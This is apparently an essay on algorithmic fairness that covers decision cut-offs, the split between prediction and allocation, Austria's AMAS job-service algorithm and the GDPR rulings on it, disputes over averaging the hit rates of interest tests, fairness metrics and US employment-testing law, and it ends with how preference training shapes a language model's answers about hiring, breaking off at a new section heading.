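|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Fund |

The forecast is 0.3 in both rows, and only the foundation's values differ. In the second row, the foundation considers losing an engineer three times as bad as wasting a grant. It could not have found that ratio in its records of past students.

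The formula also works backwards, showing how a given cutoff weighs the two kinds of error. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) describes a simple lending model that gives Alice, who earns $35,000 and has never paid late, a 14.8 per cent chance of defaulting. The bank lends to anyone below 30 per cent, so Alice gets her loan. That cutoff makes sense if a default is about 2.3 times as bad for the bank as turning away a good customer (70 divided by 30). A bank that chose 30 per cent because it sounded prudent has adopted the same ratio without discussing it.

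A well-chosen cut-off doesn't help if the forecast is of the wrong thing. If the foundation lowers its cut-off to 0.25 but applies it to Haruka's 0.2 chance of becoming an engineer, it will still turn her away. Her chance of doing well as an engineer was 0.9, which passes either cut-off.

Often the number of places is fixed, and the institution takes the highest scorers. If there are 50 grants, the cut-off is the fiftieth-highest score. The relative seriousness of the two mistakes then matters mainly in deciding how many grants to offer.

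### Whose losses count

Employers can use dollar amounts for the losses in the formula. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) explains that an employer who wants the most profit should hire everyone whose expected contribution exceeds the wage. Suppose a good recruit brings in $60,000, a bad one brings in nothing, and the wage is $36,000. A bad hire costs $36,000 and a missed good one costs $24,000, so the cut-off is a 0.6 probability that the recruit will be good. The calculation counts only the employer's losses, not what the job would have been worth to a rejected applicant.

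Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over Lakisha because it predicts she is more likely than her colleagues to have children, and Jamal because it predicts he is more likely to have elderly relatives to look after. Either might be less available outside normal hours. An economist testifies that the system isn't biased, since it maximises profits as intended. Kasy argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness would support the economist, because they treat bias as a departure from the decision-maker's own goal. He would instead ask how the decisions change the welfare of the people they affect, usually giving more weight to those worse off.

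A company could reply that it promotes people to get work done, and that looking after the worse off is a job for the tax system. This reply has some force when a firm is filling one post, but much less when the institution is a hospital or a public job service, which exists to help the people it scores.

### Prediction and allocation as separate stages

Beigang divides a decision system into a predictive model, which estimates a probability, and a decision function, which chooses what to do about it. A prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, but he thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether a decision is accurate. Either stage can also go wrong without the other. One of his imaginary employers wrongly believes that women can't work hard, and so underestimates how much profit a female applicant would bring. She is so much better qualified than her male rival that she still gets the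 job, as she should. Another employer knows that new recruits do better if a parent already works at the company, and so prefers applicants who have a parent there. Few non-Christian applicants do, because many are the children of recent immigrants. In this case the prediction is accurate, and the objection is to using it to decide who gets the job.

The remedies differ too. In one of Beigang's invented datasets, a model predicts crime from a person's neighbourhood alone. Half of the white people and half of the non-white people go on to offend, but the average prediction is 0.35 for the white group and 0.65 for the non-white group. Beigang would improve the model and leave the decision rule alone. In another dataset, a university admits applicants who will probably get good enough grades. The model is right about all eight applicants, but the university admits two of the four without dyslexia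 and only one of the four with it. If dyslexia shouldn't affect an applicant's chances, a better model won't help, and Beigang suggests that the university could use a different cut-off for dyslexic applicants.

In his example, the three rejected applicants with dyslexia all score 0.4, so a lower cut-off would admit all of them or none. All three would also fall short of the required grades. Admitting them makes sense if the university can teach them differently, or if it thinks the grade threshold was the wrong measure of success for dyslexic students.

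The second stage must settle who should get how much. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) argue that research on fair algorithms often neglects this question. A follow-up, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), compares four principles: equality, desert, need and efficiency. An institution picks a principle and something measurable to represent it, which it predicts if it can't be observed yet. In one example, a university department predicts each researcher's future h-index, a measure based on how often other researchers cite their papers. The principle determines whether a high or a low forecast favours a person. To allocate job interviews by desert, the department invites the candidates with the highest predictions, but to allocate a career support programme by need, it chooses the staff with the lowest.

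Another example in the paper has two units of help and three people, whom we can call Anna, Bruno and Clara. Their outcomes start at 2, 4 and 1, and help would add 2, 3 and 4 respectively. There are three ways to allocate the two units. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone has the same outcome.

| Who gets help | Anna, Bruno and Clara end with | Total | Gini coefficient |
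|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Bruno | 4, 7, 1 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Anna and Clara | 4, 4, 5 | 13 | 0.05 |
| Bruno and Clara | 2, 7, 5 | 14 | 0.24 |

People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whom to help. Efficiency, meaning the highest total, favours Bruno and Clara. Equality of outcome favours Anna and Clara, and so does need, since those two start furthest behind. Equality of treatment calls for a lottery. We can't judge by desert until we know what the three have done.

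*From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes the choice of principle as the result of bargaining among institutions, politicians, candidates and the public. It suggests ways to combine principles, such as weighting them or using one to break ties in another, but doesn't rank them. It also says there is little room for moral debate at the prediction stage, where the aim is to be accurate for everyone. That is plausible only once somebody has chosen what to predict. The hospitals that predicted cost had, in effect, chosen a principle when they bought the software. The two-stage view can allow for this by counting the choice of label as part of the decision, as Beigang does when he says the predicted property must be a permissible basis for allocating the good. An institution that takes this approach has to settle its principle before anyone trains a model.

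### Justice in the prediction itself

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, accept that predictions and decisions differ, but argue that justice matters to both. They hold that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for advantaged ones.

Suppose the foundation's model misjudges 10 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, because most of its records are about men. Giving the women's records more weight would cut the women's error rate to 15 per cent and raise the men's to 11. Among 1,900 men and 100 women, total mistakes would rise from 215 to 224. A developer who cared only about overall accuracy would leave the model as it was. Lazar and Stone would presumably make the change, although their principle doesn't specify how large a decline in accuracy is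 disproportionate.

They justify this priority partly by how such models arise. Researchers and engineers have often treated advantaged people as the normal case, so sensors, medical research and censuses work better for the better-off, which helps keep others at a disadvantage. A model that performs worse for a group is more unjust if the cause is itself objectionable than if it is only an innocent statistical artefact. A powerful organisation's endorsement also makes the model more unjust.

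Lazar and Stone's best argument for applying these concerns to the prediction, and not only to the decision, is that institutions defend their decisions by pointing to the predictions behind them. If the foundation had judged its model by whether it led to the right grants, it could not then cite the model as evidence that the grants were right. They also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society would bypass the people with the authority to decide. So they recommend testing a model over a range of reasonable cut-offs, perhaps 0.25 to 0.5 in the foundation's case, and leaving the choice of cut-off to the institution.

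This position is closer to the two-stage view than it first appears. Beigang also wants unbiased predictions, and *From fair predictions to just decisions?* says that errors should not depend systematically on a person's characteristics. But Lazar and Stone put disadvantaged groups first, whereas a rule of equal errors would count just as much against a model that performed worse for men. Lazar and Stone seem right that accuracy alone can't settle the matter. Somebody has to decide whose errors to reduce, and in the example above, pursuing overall accuracy means reducing the larger group's errors.

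A different worry applies even to accurate predictions. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative if certain past injustices had not happened. In the paper's examples, a predictive policing algorithm fails this test and a camera-based system passes. The paper concludes that punishing people based on evidence that fails is more problematic than punishing them based on evidence that passes. Refusing a grant isn't a punishment, so this conclusion doesn't directly apply to a foundation that marks Haruka down for being a woman, though someone could try to extend it.

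### High risk is not high benefit

Institutions often rank people by risk when deciding who gets help. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* mentions a New Zealand project to identify newborns at high risk of maltreatment and give their families priority for preventive services. Ranking by risk can send help to people who benefit very little from it.

Imagine two unemployed people. Without help, A has an 80 per cent chance of still being out of work in a year, and B has a 50 per cent chance. A training course would reduce A's risk to 78 per cent and B's to 20 per cent.

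| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Benefit | Extra people in work per 100 helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 2 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 30 |

A job service that ranks people by risk will train A. If it has 100 places and enough people of each type to fill them, ranking by risk will get 2 more people into work, while ranking by benefit will get 30 more into work.

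The two rankings agree if help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If the course cut every risk by a quarter, A's risk would fall by 20 points and B's by 12.5. The rankings can also agree for other reasons. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* gives the example of a kidney transplant that adds the most years for the patient with the shortest life expectancy, so the same person ranks first on both need and efficiency. Data beyond the risk scores are needed to tell whether the rankings agree in a particular programme.

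Someone might still want to train A, who is worse off. The principle of need, as that paper defines it, ranks people by how far they are from an acceptable position before they get any help. But to choose A here, we would have to think that finding A a job is more than 15 times as important as finding one for B. It might be better to look for a different kind of help for A, such as childcare or treatment for a bad back, since the 2 points measure only the effect of this course.

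Institutions have a practical reason to use risk. They can estimate it from ordinary records, while estimating benefit requires comparing similar people with and without help. The job service could take 200 people like B, choose 100 by lottery for the course, and count how many in each half were out of work a year later. Even then it would learn only the average benefit for people like B, some of whom might gain nothing.

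### The Austrian job-service algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, tried to allocate support using a forecast. From 2016 it developed a system called AMAS, which estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. According to a judgment by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the system used ten facts:

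- age group, sex and nationality group
- education, occupation and previous career
- health impairments and care responsibilities
- the regional labour market and the length of the person's case with the AMS

The Austrian employment algorithm left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing. It sorted education into only three levels, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, so advisers had to assess anything more detailed themselves.

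AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. To use its money more efficiently, the AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People with high chances would get help to find a job quickly. Those with low chances would keep access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not to expensive specialist training.

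This rule is more sophisticated than helping whoever is at the highest risk. The natural argument for it is that people with high chances will find work anyway and people with low chances probably won't find it even with training, so the middle group has the most to gain. That may be true on average, but the AMAS scores could not be used to check it, because they forecast employment and not the difference that training would make. Some people in the bottom group might have had low chances because they lacked the training they were denied under the rule.

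The rule also determines whether discrimination in the labour market improves or reduces a person's access to support. Suppose employers are reluctant to hire women over 50, and the model accurately gives them lower scores. A woman who drops from the high group to the middle one will be offered more support, while a woman who drops from the middle group to the low one will lose access to the costly courses.

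Decisions based on other principles would have used the same forecast differently, or ignored it. Discussing support for jobseekers, Kuppler and colleagues suggest that a desert principle might favour people who had contributed more to public welfare. A sufficiency principle would concentrate support on people whose resources fall below a set minimum, and a priority principle would rank people by hardship.

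### When a score is itself a decision in law

The legal dispute over AMAS was mostly about whether the AMS had a sufficient legal basis for the system and whether a computer was making the decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that only produces scores might think the article doesn't apply to it, because someone else decides what to do with the scores.

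The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes it to lenders. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

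Its main reason, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof quotes, was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The credit agency would not have to give a rejected borrower an explanation, because it had only prepared a figure. The bank might have to give one but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the scoring relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, put their case and contest the decision.

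The ruling is consistent with the distinction between prediction and decision, because it does not treat every probability as a decision. The same score could count as a decision if a bank nearly always follows it, but not if another bank treats it as a minor consideration. This depends on the decision rule people actually use, regardless of who is formally responsible for deciding.

This became the central question for AMAS. Austria's data protection authority had banned the system in August 2020, with effect from the following January, when advisers were due to start using it routinely. The authority found that no sufficiently specific law authorised the system. It also thought that some advisers might simply adopt the score, and that the internal guidelines telling them to decide for themselves were not binding enough to prevent this. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in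 December 2020. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that judgment, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS once more. It found that advisers kept full authority over the decision, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) summarises. According to PPC Land, the court noted that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored how often they made any. These are real safeguards. But the AMS never began the planned compulsory use of AMAS, so the court had to rely heavily on training, instructions and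 monitoring arrangements to judge how advisers would behave. (How far people defer to scores in practice is a separate question.)

The victory came too late because the ban had also covered storing and processing the data, and the AMS had deleted everything in autumn 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told reporters that this had destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about 2.5 million euros. He said the AMS would not revive AMAS, and that today one would probably use AI instead of its regression calculations.

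If a score does count as a decision, the person can ask how it came about. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court ruled in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the credit agency says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

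Austrian courts have since limited who can use this right. In a case decided on 11 June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such a company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments after a poor report. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the agency's appeal, reasoning that the agency's customers relied on such scores when deciding whether to sign contracts. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the possibility of an automated decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular one about this man or how it had affected him. Someone in his position may find that hard to prove, since only the company knows how its software used the score.

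## What evaluation measures reward

Sellers of scoring systems usually quote a figure for how often their system is right. That figure depends on what the developers count as right and how they average the results. Both choices can favour a system that predicts what people will do over one that finds what would suit them. American psychologists argued about this in the 1970s, over questionnaires that suggested careers to students.

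John Holland, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, published one of these questionnaires, the Self-Directed Search, in 1970. It scores a person on six types of interest: Realistic (practical and physical work), Investigative (science and analysis), Artistic, Social (helping others), Enterprising (persuading and leading) and Conventional (organising and detail). Holland sorted jobs into the same six types so people could look up jobs that matched their highest score. He believed that people whose type matches their work are more satisfied, stay longer and perform better. In *The Development, Evolution, and Status of Holland’s Theory of Vocational Personalities*, Nauta finds some support for this, though a match seems to have only modest predictive power.

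The dispute was about how to report the scores. A raw score is the total of a person's answers, while a same-sex norm compares that total with the totals of other people of the same sex. Suppose Haruka scores 8 for Social interests and 6 for Investigative ones, and the averages for women are 8 and 3. Her highest raw score is Social, which points towards jobs like teaching. But she is average among women for Social interests and well above average for Investigative ones, so same-sex norms would point her towards science.

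### One set of results, two averages

In 1975 Holland and Gary Gottfredson compared the two kinds of score for women at two colleges. They counted a hit when a woman's highest score matched the type of job she later preferred, and concluded that same-sex norms made the predictions much worse. Prediger reanalysed their figures in *Alternatives for Validating Interest Inventories Against Group Membership Criteria* (1976), leaving out the Realistic type, which only four women preferred. The last column below shows the results if the researchers had ignored the test and predicted "Social" for every woman.

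| Preferred type of job | Women | Hit rate, raw scores | Hit rate, same-sex norms | Hit rate, "Social" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative | 139 | 45% | 52% | 0% |
| Artistic | 117 | 49% | 46% | 0% |
| Social | 657 | 73% | 24% | 100% |
| Enterprising | 48 | 4% | 21% | 0% |
| Conventional | 24 | 29% | 54% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 985 | 62% | 31% | 67% |
| Unweighted average | | 40% | 39% | 20% |

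The weighted average is the ordinary hit rate, the number of hits divided by the number of women. Raw scores produced about 608 hits among the 985 women, and 480 of those hits were in the Social group. Same-sex norms produced about 307 hits. Among the 328 women outside the Social group, same-sex norms produced more hits than raw scores, 149 compared with 129.

Prediger's unweighted average of the five hit rates was (45 + 49 + 73 + 4 + 29) ÷ 5 = 40 per cent for raw scores and (52 + 46 + 24 + 21 + 54) ÷ 5 = 39 per cent for same-sex norms. Writing "Social" on every report scores higher than both methods on the weighted average but much lower than both on the unweighted one.

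Prediger points out that the weighted result would have been quite different if the Conventional group had been the largest. If 657 women had preferred Conventional jobs and 24 Social ones, with the same hit rates within each group, raw scores would have averaged 33 per cent and same-sex norms 50 per cent. But small groups make the unweighted average unstable. One more hit among the 24 Conventional women would have raised it by 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between the two methods on that average.

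### What people will enter and what they should consider

Prediger thought that how to average across groups depended on the test's purpose. To predict which jobs people will enter or prefer, researchers should weight the groups by their shares of the population, not of the sample. To suggest jobs that people should consider, they should weight the groups equally. By that standard, a good test would suggest engineering to most engineers and horse-shoeing to most horse-shoers, however few horse-shoers there are. If a girl's interests match those of engineers, her report should suggest engineering, and she can find out separately that few engineers are women.

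Prediger and Cole (1975) had already explained in *Sex-Role Socialization and Employment Realities* why they distrusted the ordinary hit rate. In the 1970 census, 70 per cent of employed women with some college education worked in Social jobs, compared with 20 per cent of employed men with the same education. Anyone who had predicted Social jobs for every college-bound girl 30 or 40 years earlier would have been right 70 per cent of the time. They added that if interest scores ought to mirror employment, a test in the 1850s should have suggested farming to nearly all men and homemaking to nearly all women.

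Prediger also imagined a society built on castes. There, a test designed to predict which occupations people enter would suggest few outside a person's caste. A test designed to find compatible occupations might suggest many outside it, but would be bad at predicting which ones people enter.

This example shows a weakness in his own remedy. Suppose the society has 100 potters and 100 weavers, all born into their trade, and half of each group would be happier in the other trade. On both averages, a questionnaire about caste alone would have a hit rate of 100 per cent, while a perfect test of interests would have a hit rate of 50 per cent. Equal weighting doesn't help, because predictions are still checked against the jobs people ended up in.

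Prediger and Cole dealt with part of this problem by recommending that researchers study people who are settled and satisfied in their work. If we leave out the 100 unhappy potters and weavers, the interest test scores 100 per cent, but so does the question about caste. To tell which of the two identifies suitable work, someone would have to let some potters' children try weaving.

### The case for raw scores

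In papers reprinted in Holland's *My Life with a Theory* (2020), Holland and Gottfredson argue that interest tests have several purposes, such as reassuring people, narrowing their search or widening it. If the aim is to describe someone's present interests, the scores should reflect the experiences that shaped those interests, which have usually differed between men and women. Removing sex differences from the scores would make the description less accurate. They accept that scores need not reflect sex differences when the aim is to widen a search.

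They also object that the unweighted average can hide many mistakes in a large group. Their example is a study by Prediger and two colleagues, which *Development and Validation of Sex-Balanced Interest Inventory Scales* (Hanson, Prediger and Schussel, 1977) cites in favour of same-sex norms. The study compared the interests of community-college students in 1970 with their jobs or job plans in 1975. For women, the unweighted average was 44 per cent with same-sex norms and 36 per cent with raw scores. The overall hit rate, which the study had not reported, was 48 per cent with same-sex norms and 61 per cent with raw scores. The unweighted average had counted 37 women in the Enterprising group as heavily as 260 in the Social group.

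Each side preferred the average that favoured its own test. (Holland had written the Self-Directed Search, and Prediger worked for ACT, which had a rival questionnaire that used norms.) Holland and Gottfredson sensibly suggested that researchers report both averages, along with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Writing "Social" on every report gets a kappa of 0, because its 67 per cent agreement is exactly what chance would produce. But kappa doesn't solve the problem in the caste example, where a question about caste would get the maximum kappa of 1.

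Holland and his colleagues, whom Prediger and Cole quote, also worried that same-sex norms would mislead many women by matching their interests to jobs they usually do not get. Prediger and Cole replied that women's interests could still be appropriate to those jobs, and that discrimination might explain why women don't get them. Their reply seems right about suitability. A student also needs to know her chances of being hired, but a counsellor can give her that information separately.

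In a 1979 talk, Holland argued that researchers should also study how tests affect the people who take them. He reviewed experiments that had assigned students at random to take an interest test, see a counsellor or get no help. Quite different tests had similar small benefits for both sexes, and no experiment had found any harm. Students mainly wanted reassurance about a job they already had in mind. Women hoped for much the same jobs before and after the test.

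These experiments suggest that the choice between raw scores and norms mattered less than either side had assumed. But they measured outcomes such as satisfaction, self-understanding and career plans, at most about three months later, so they could not show whether a test had led someone to overlook a career she would have done well in.

### Later evidence on interest tests

Prediger's side next tried to remove the sex differences from the questions. Hanson and colleagues tested more than 200 questions on 10,211 people and kept 90. Men's and women's scores on the resulting scales had a median overlap of 92 per cent. *Criterion-Related Validity of Sex-Restrictive and Unisex Interest Scales* compares this test with an older one that was scored both with and without same-sex norms. About 1,600 school-leavers and 2,000 final-year college students took both tests, and all three kinds of score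 matched their chosen occupations or degree subjects about equally well. So a test can give men and women similar suggestions without losing accuracy, at least by this measure.

Men and women still differ in their interests. *Men and things, women and people* (2009) combined data on 503,188 people and found that men preferred working with things and women with people, by 0.93 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 82 per cent of men lean more towards things than the average woman does. Morris (2016), in *Vocational Interests in the United States*, found a similar gap. Pässler, Beinicke and Hell (2013), in *Gender-Related Differential Validity and Differential Prediction in Interest Inventories*, found evidence that a standard Holland-type questionnaire did not predict fit and satisfaction at work equally well for men and women. Dropping the questions that worked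 most differently for the two sexes reduced the bias only slightly.

*How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?* (Hanna, 2018) combined 130 studies of 309,033 people and estimated an average hit rate of 50.3 per cent. The estimate was 54 per cent for same-sex norms and 46 per cent for raw scores, but differences among the scoring methods were not statistically significant. The definition of a hit mattered more, with a hit rate of 71 per cent in studies that compared people with the average of a reference group and 44 per cent in studies that matched jobs or courses to Holland's six types.

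The hit rate also varied with timing, from 55 per cent when researchers recorded interests and careers at the same time to 40 per cent when they recorded careers later. Without one very large study, the rates were 53 and 46 per cent. A miss can mean that the test was wrong about someone's interests, or that the person ended up in an unsuitable job. We can't tell from a hit rate how many misses were of each kind.

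### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and calibration

Machine-learning developers use both of Prediger's averages under other names. Accuracy is the weighted hit rate, and balanced accuracy is the unweighted one:

accuracy = Σ π_g · r_g

balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ r_g

Here π_g is group g's share of all cases, r_g is the hit rate within that group, and K is the number of groups. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a model that predicts that nobody will default has an accuracy of 95 per cent. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent, the average of 100 per cent for those who repay and 0 per cent for those who default. Developers can use balanced accuracy to detect a model that always predicts the largest group, but they still treat the recorded outcome as the right answer.

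When a model produces probabilities, developers can also check whether they are calibrated, meaning that a share s of the people who score s have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

For the thousand people in the foundation's records with files like Haruka's, scores of 0.2 for the women and 0.6 for the men are perfectly calibrated. So is a score of 0.4 for everyone, although it doesn't distinguish between them. Calibration also concerns only the chosen outcome Y, so Haruka's 0.2 is no guide to whether she would do well as an engineer. The hospital algorithm's accurate cost forecasts were likewise a poor guide to need.

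### Equal opportunity needs a label for "qualified"

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a measure that sounds closer to merit in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They start with the people who have the good outcome, such as those who would repay a loan. A model provides equal opportunity if it accepts the same share of these people in each group:

P(accepted | Y = 1, group A) = P(accepted | Y = 1, group B)

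This share is called the true-positive rate. Y is whatever outcome the developers chose, so Y = 1 does not necessarily mean "qualified". Suppose 100 of the 500 women and 300 of the 500 men in the foundation's records would become engineers, and the foundation predicted perfectly who they were and gave grants to exactly those people. Suppose also that nine in ten of all 1,000 applicants would do well as engineers if they got the chance.

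| Label for "qualified" | Share of qualified women who get grants | Share of qualified men who get grants |
|---|---|---|
| Became an engineer | 100 of 100 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Would do well as an engineer | 90 of 450 (20%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |

The foundation satisfies equal opportunity and its forecasts are 100 per cent accurate when the label is "became an engineer", but a qualified man is three times as likely as a qualified woman to get a grant when the label is "would do well".

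The better label is also harder to obtain. The hearing-aid firm's true-positive rates were 50 per cent for group A (100 of 200 capable applicants) and 25 per cent for group B (50 of 200). If it used only its records of the people it hired, it would calculate 100 per cent for both.

### Measures for belief and measures for action

Even with a good label, a calibrated score can give unequal true-positive rates. Suppose 100 people apply to the foundation from each of two schools, North and South. Each applicant's score for doing well as an engineer is either 0.8 or 0.3, the scores are calibrated at both schools, and the foundation funds everyone who scores 0.8.

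| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 0.8, who get grants | 60, of whom 48 would do well | 20, of whom 16 would do well |
| Applicants with 0.3, who do not | 40, of whom 12 would do well | 80, of whom 24 would do well |
| True-positive rate | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Wrong acceptances | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong rejections | 12 | 24 |

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that some measures concern what we should believe about people and others concern how we should treat them. Because the scores are calibrated, an official who sees a 0.8 should believe the same thing about an applicant from either school. But fairness is usually about actions, so Hellman thinks calibration is a poor measure of it. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how an institution weighs the harm of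 one mistake against the harm of the other. The foundation makes one wrong rejection for every wrong acceptance at North, and six at South. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives an example that shows why unequal error rates between groups can't prove that predictions are unfair. People in two rooms hold coins, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. No method predicts the results better than reading the labels, and predicting this way wrongs no one. Yet the error rates will usually differ between the rooms if they contain different mixtures of coins.

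Hedden's example is a good reason not to demand equal error rates in every case, but applicants don't have exact labels. The foundation should find out whether it could have distinguished South's 24 capable but rejected applicants from the other 56 it turned down. Perhaps South offers no advanced maths, and an interview would have shown who could manage it. Better information would then reduce the gap. Hellman also sees improving accuracy as a way to make algorithms fairer.

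Hellman's ratio also depends on the label, because a refusal can cause the failure that makes it look correct.

### Validity in employment testing

Psychologists who design employment tests look for evidence that a test is valid, meaning fit for the way people use it. In the United States they traditionally distinguish three kinds of evidence. The hearing-aid firm could collect criterion-related evidence by giving applicants a reasoning test and later checking whether the high scorers missed fewer faults at work. It could rely on content evidence if the test was a sample of the job, such as finding the fault in a real circuit. It would have construct evidence if it could show that the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, and that the trait matters for the work.

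Criterion-related evidence is only as good as the performance measure it uses. Content evidence requires the firm to analyse the job and say which tasks matter, so the firm comes closer to stating a standard openly.

The US Supreme Court made this a legal matter in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina in the lowest-paid department. It required new recruits to the better departments to have a high-school diploma. On the day in July 1965 when the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, it added two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones. Yet White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if a requirement has this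 effect and is not related to job performance. It said that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

A model trained on Duke Power's staff records might have predicted very accurately who worked in the better departments, since the company had reserved those departments for White workers and then for people with diplomas. Under the Griggs rule, this accuracy would not have been a defence.

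Evidence about performance can be weak too. In Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975), a company had compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of its workers. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used.

Federal agencies set out how to apply these rulings in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The hearing-aid firm hired 30 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.4. If the groups differed by race, the firm would need to show that its selection method was valid, using one of the three kinds of evidence. An employer can still satisfy the Guidelines with some convenient proxies for performance, including absenteeism and length of service, if it can show that they matter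 to the job.

Congress put the Griggs rule into statute in 1991. An employer whose practice has an unequal effect must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close such complaints. The Guidelines depend on agency support, but the 1991 statute binds the courts until Congress changes it, and rejected applicants can still sue.

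### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California software company, in 2023. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His proposed class action, Mobley v. Workday, is the first to target AI screening software so broadly, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

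One issue is whether a software supplier can be liable when its customers reject applicants. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions, much as the credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she ruled that the company could face claims under California law over applicants in other states, because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. She did not decide in any of these rulings whether the software discriminated.

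Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday replies that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That doesn't settle whether an unbroken work history is a qualification. If recruiters have tended to avoid applicants with gaps, a model trained on their choices could predict those choices well by ranking such applicants lower. To justify a criterion that screens out disabled people, an employer would need evidence that it is related to the job, for example that people with gaps do the work less well.

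## Language models asked who is likely and who should be chosen

A model trained on hiring records can predict only the outcome it was trained to predict. With a chatbot, a recruiter can supply two CVs and ask who is likely to get the job or who should get it, and the chatbot will answer either question. It depends on the chatbot's training and the wording of the request whether the two answers differ when they should.

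### Why one model can answer both questions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Some of this text, such as labour statistics and news of appointments, reports what happened, while job adverts and codes of conduct describe ideals. A company's account of its own staff often mixes the two. Sentences aren't labelled as reports or ideals, so the model has to learn the difference from context. "In practice, most firms" usually leads into a report and "the successful candidate will" into an ideal, but "Describe an engineer" could lead into either.

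Developers then train the model on approval. People, or another model standing in for them, compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In a common version of the method, the best possible result gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability of

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here r is the approval score, β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The formula multiplies an answer's earlier probability by a factor that grows with how much people liked the answer.

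Suppose a user asks which of two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman, is likely to get an engineering job. Before training on raters' preferences, the model answers "the man" 60 per cent of the time and "neither is more likely" 40 per cent. If raters like the second answer enough to triple its weight, the weights become 0.6 and 1.2, and the model answers "the man" a third of the time, even though employers have not changed. The raters might have been right to prefer the second answer from a model that was choosing whom to hire, but the preference causes errors when it carries over to questions about what employers do.

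### Answers that drift towards an ideal

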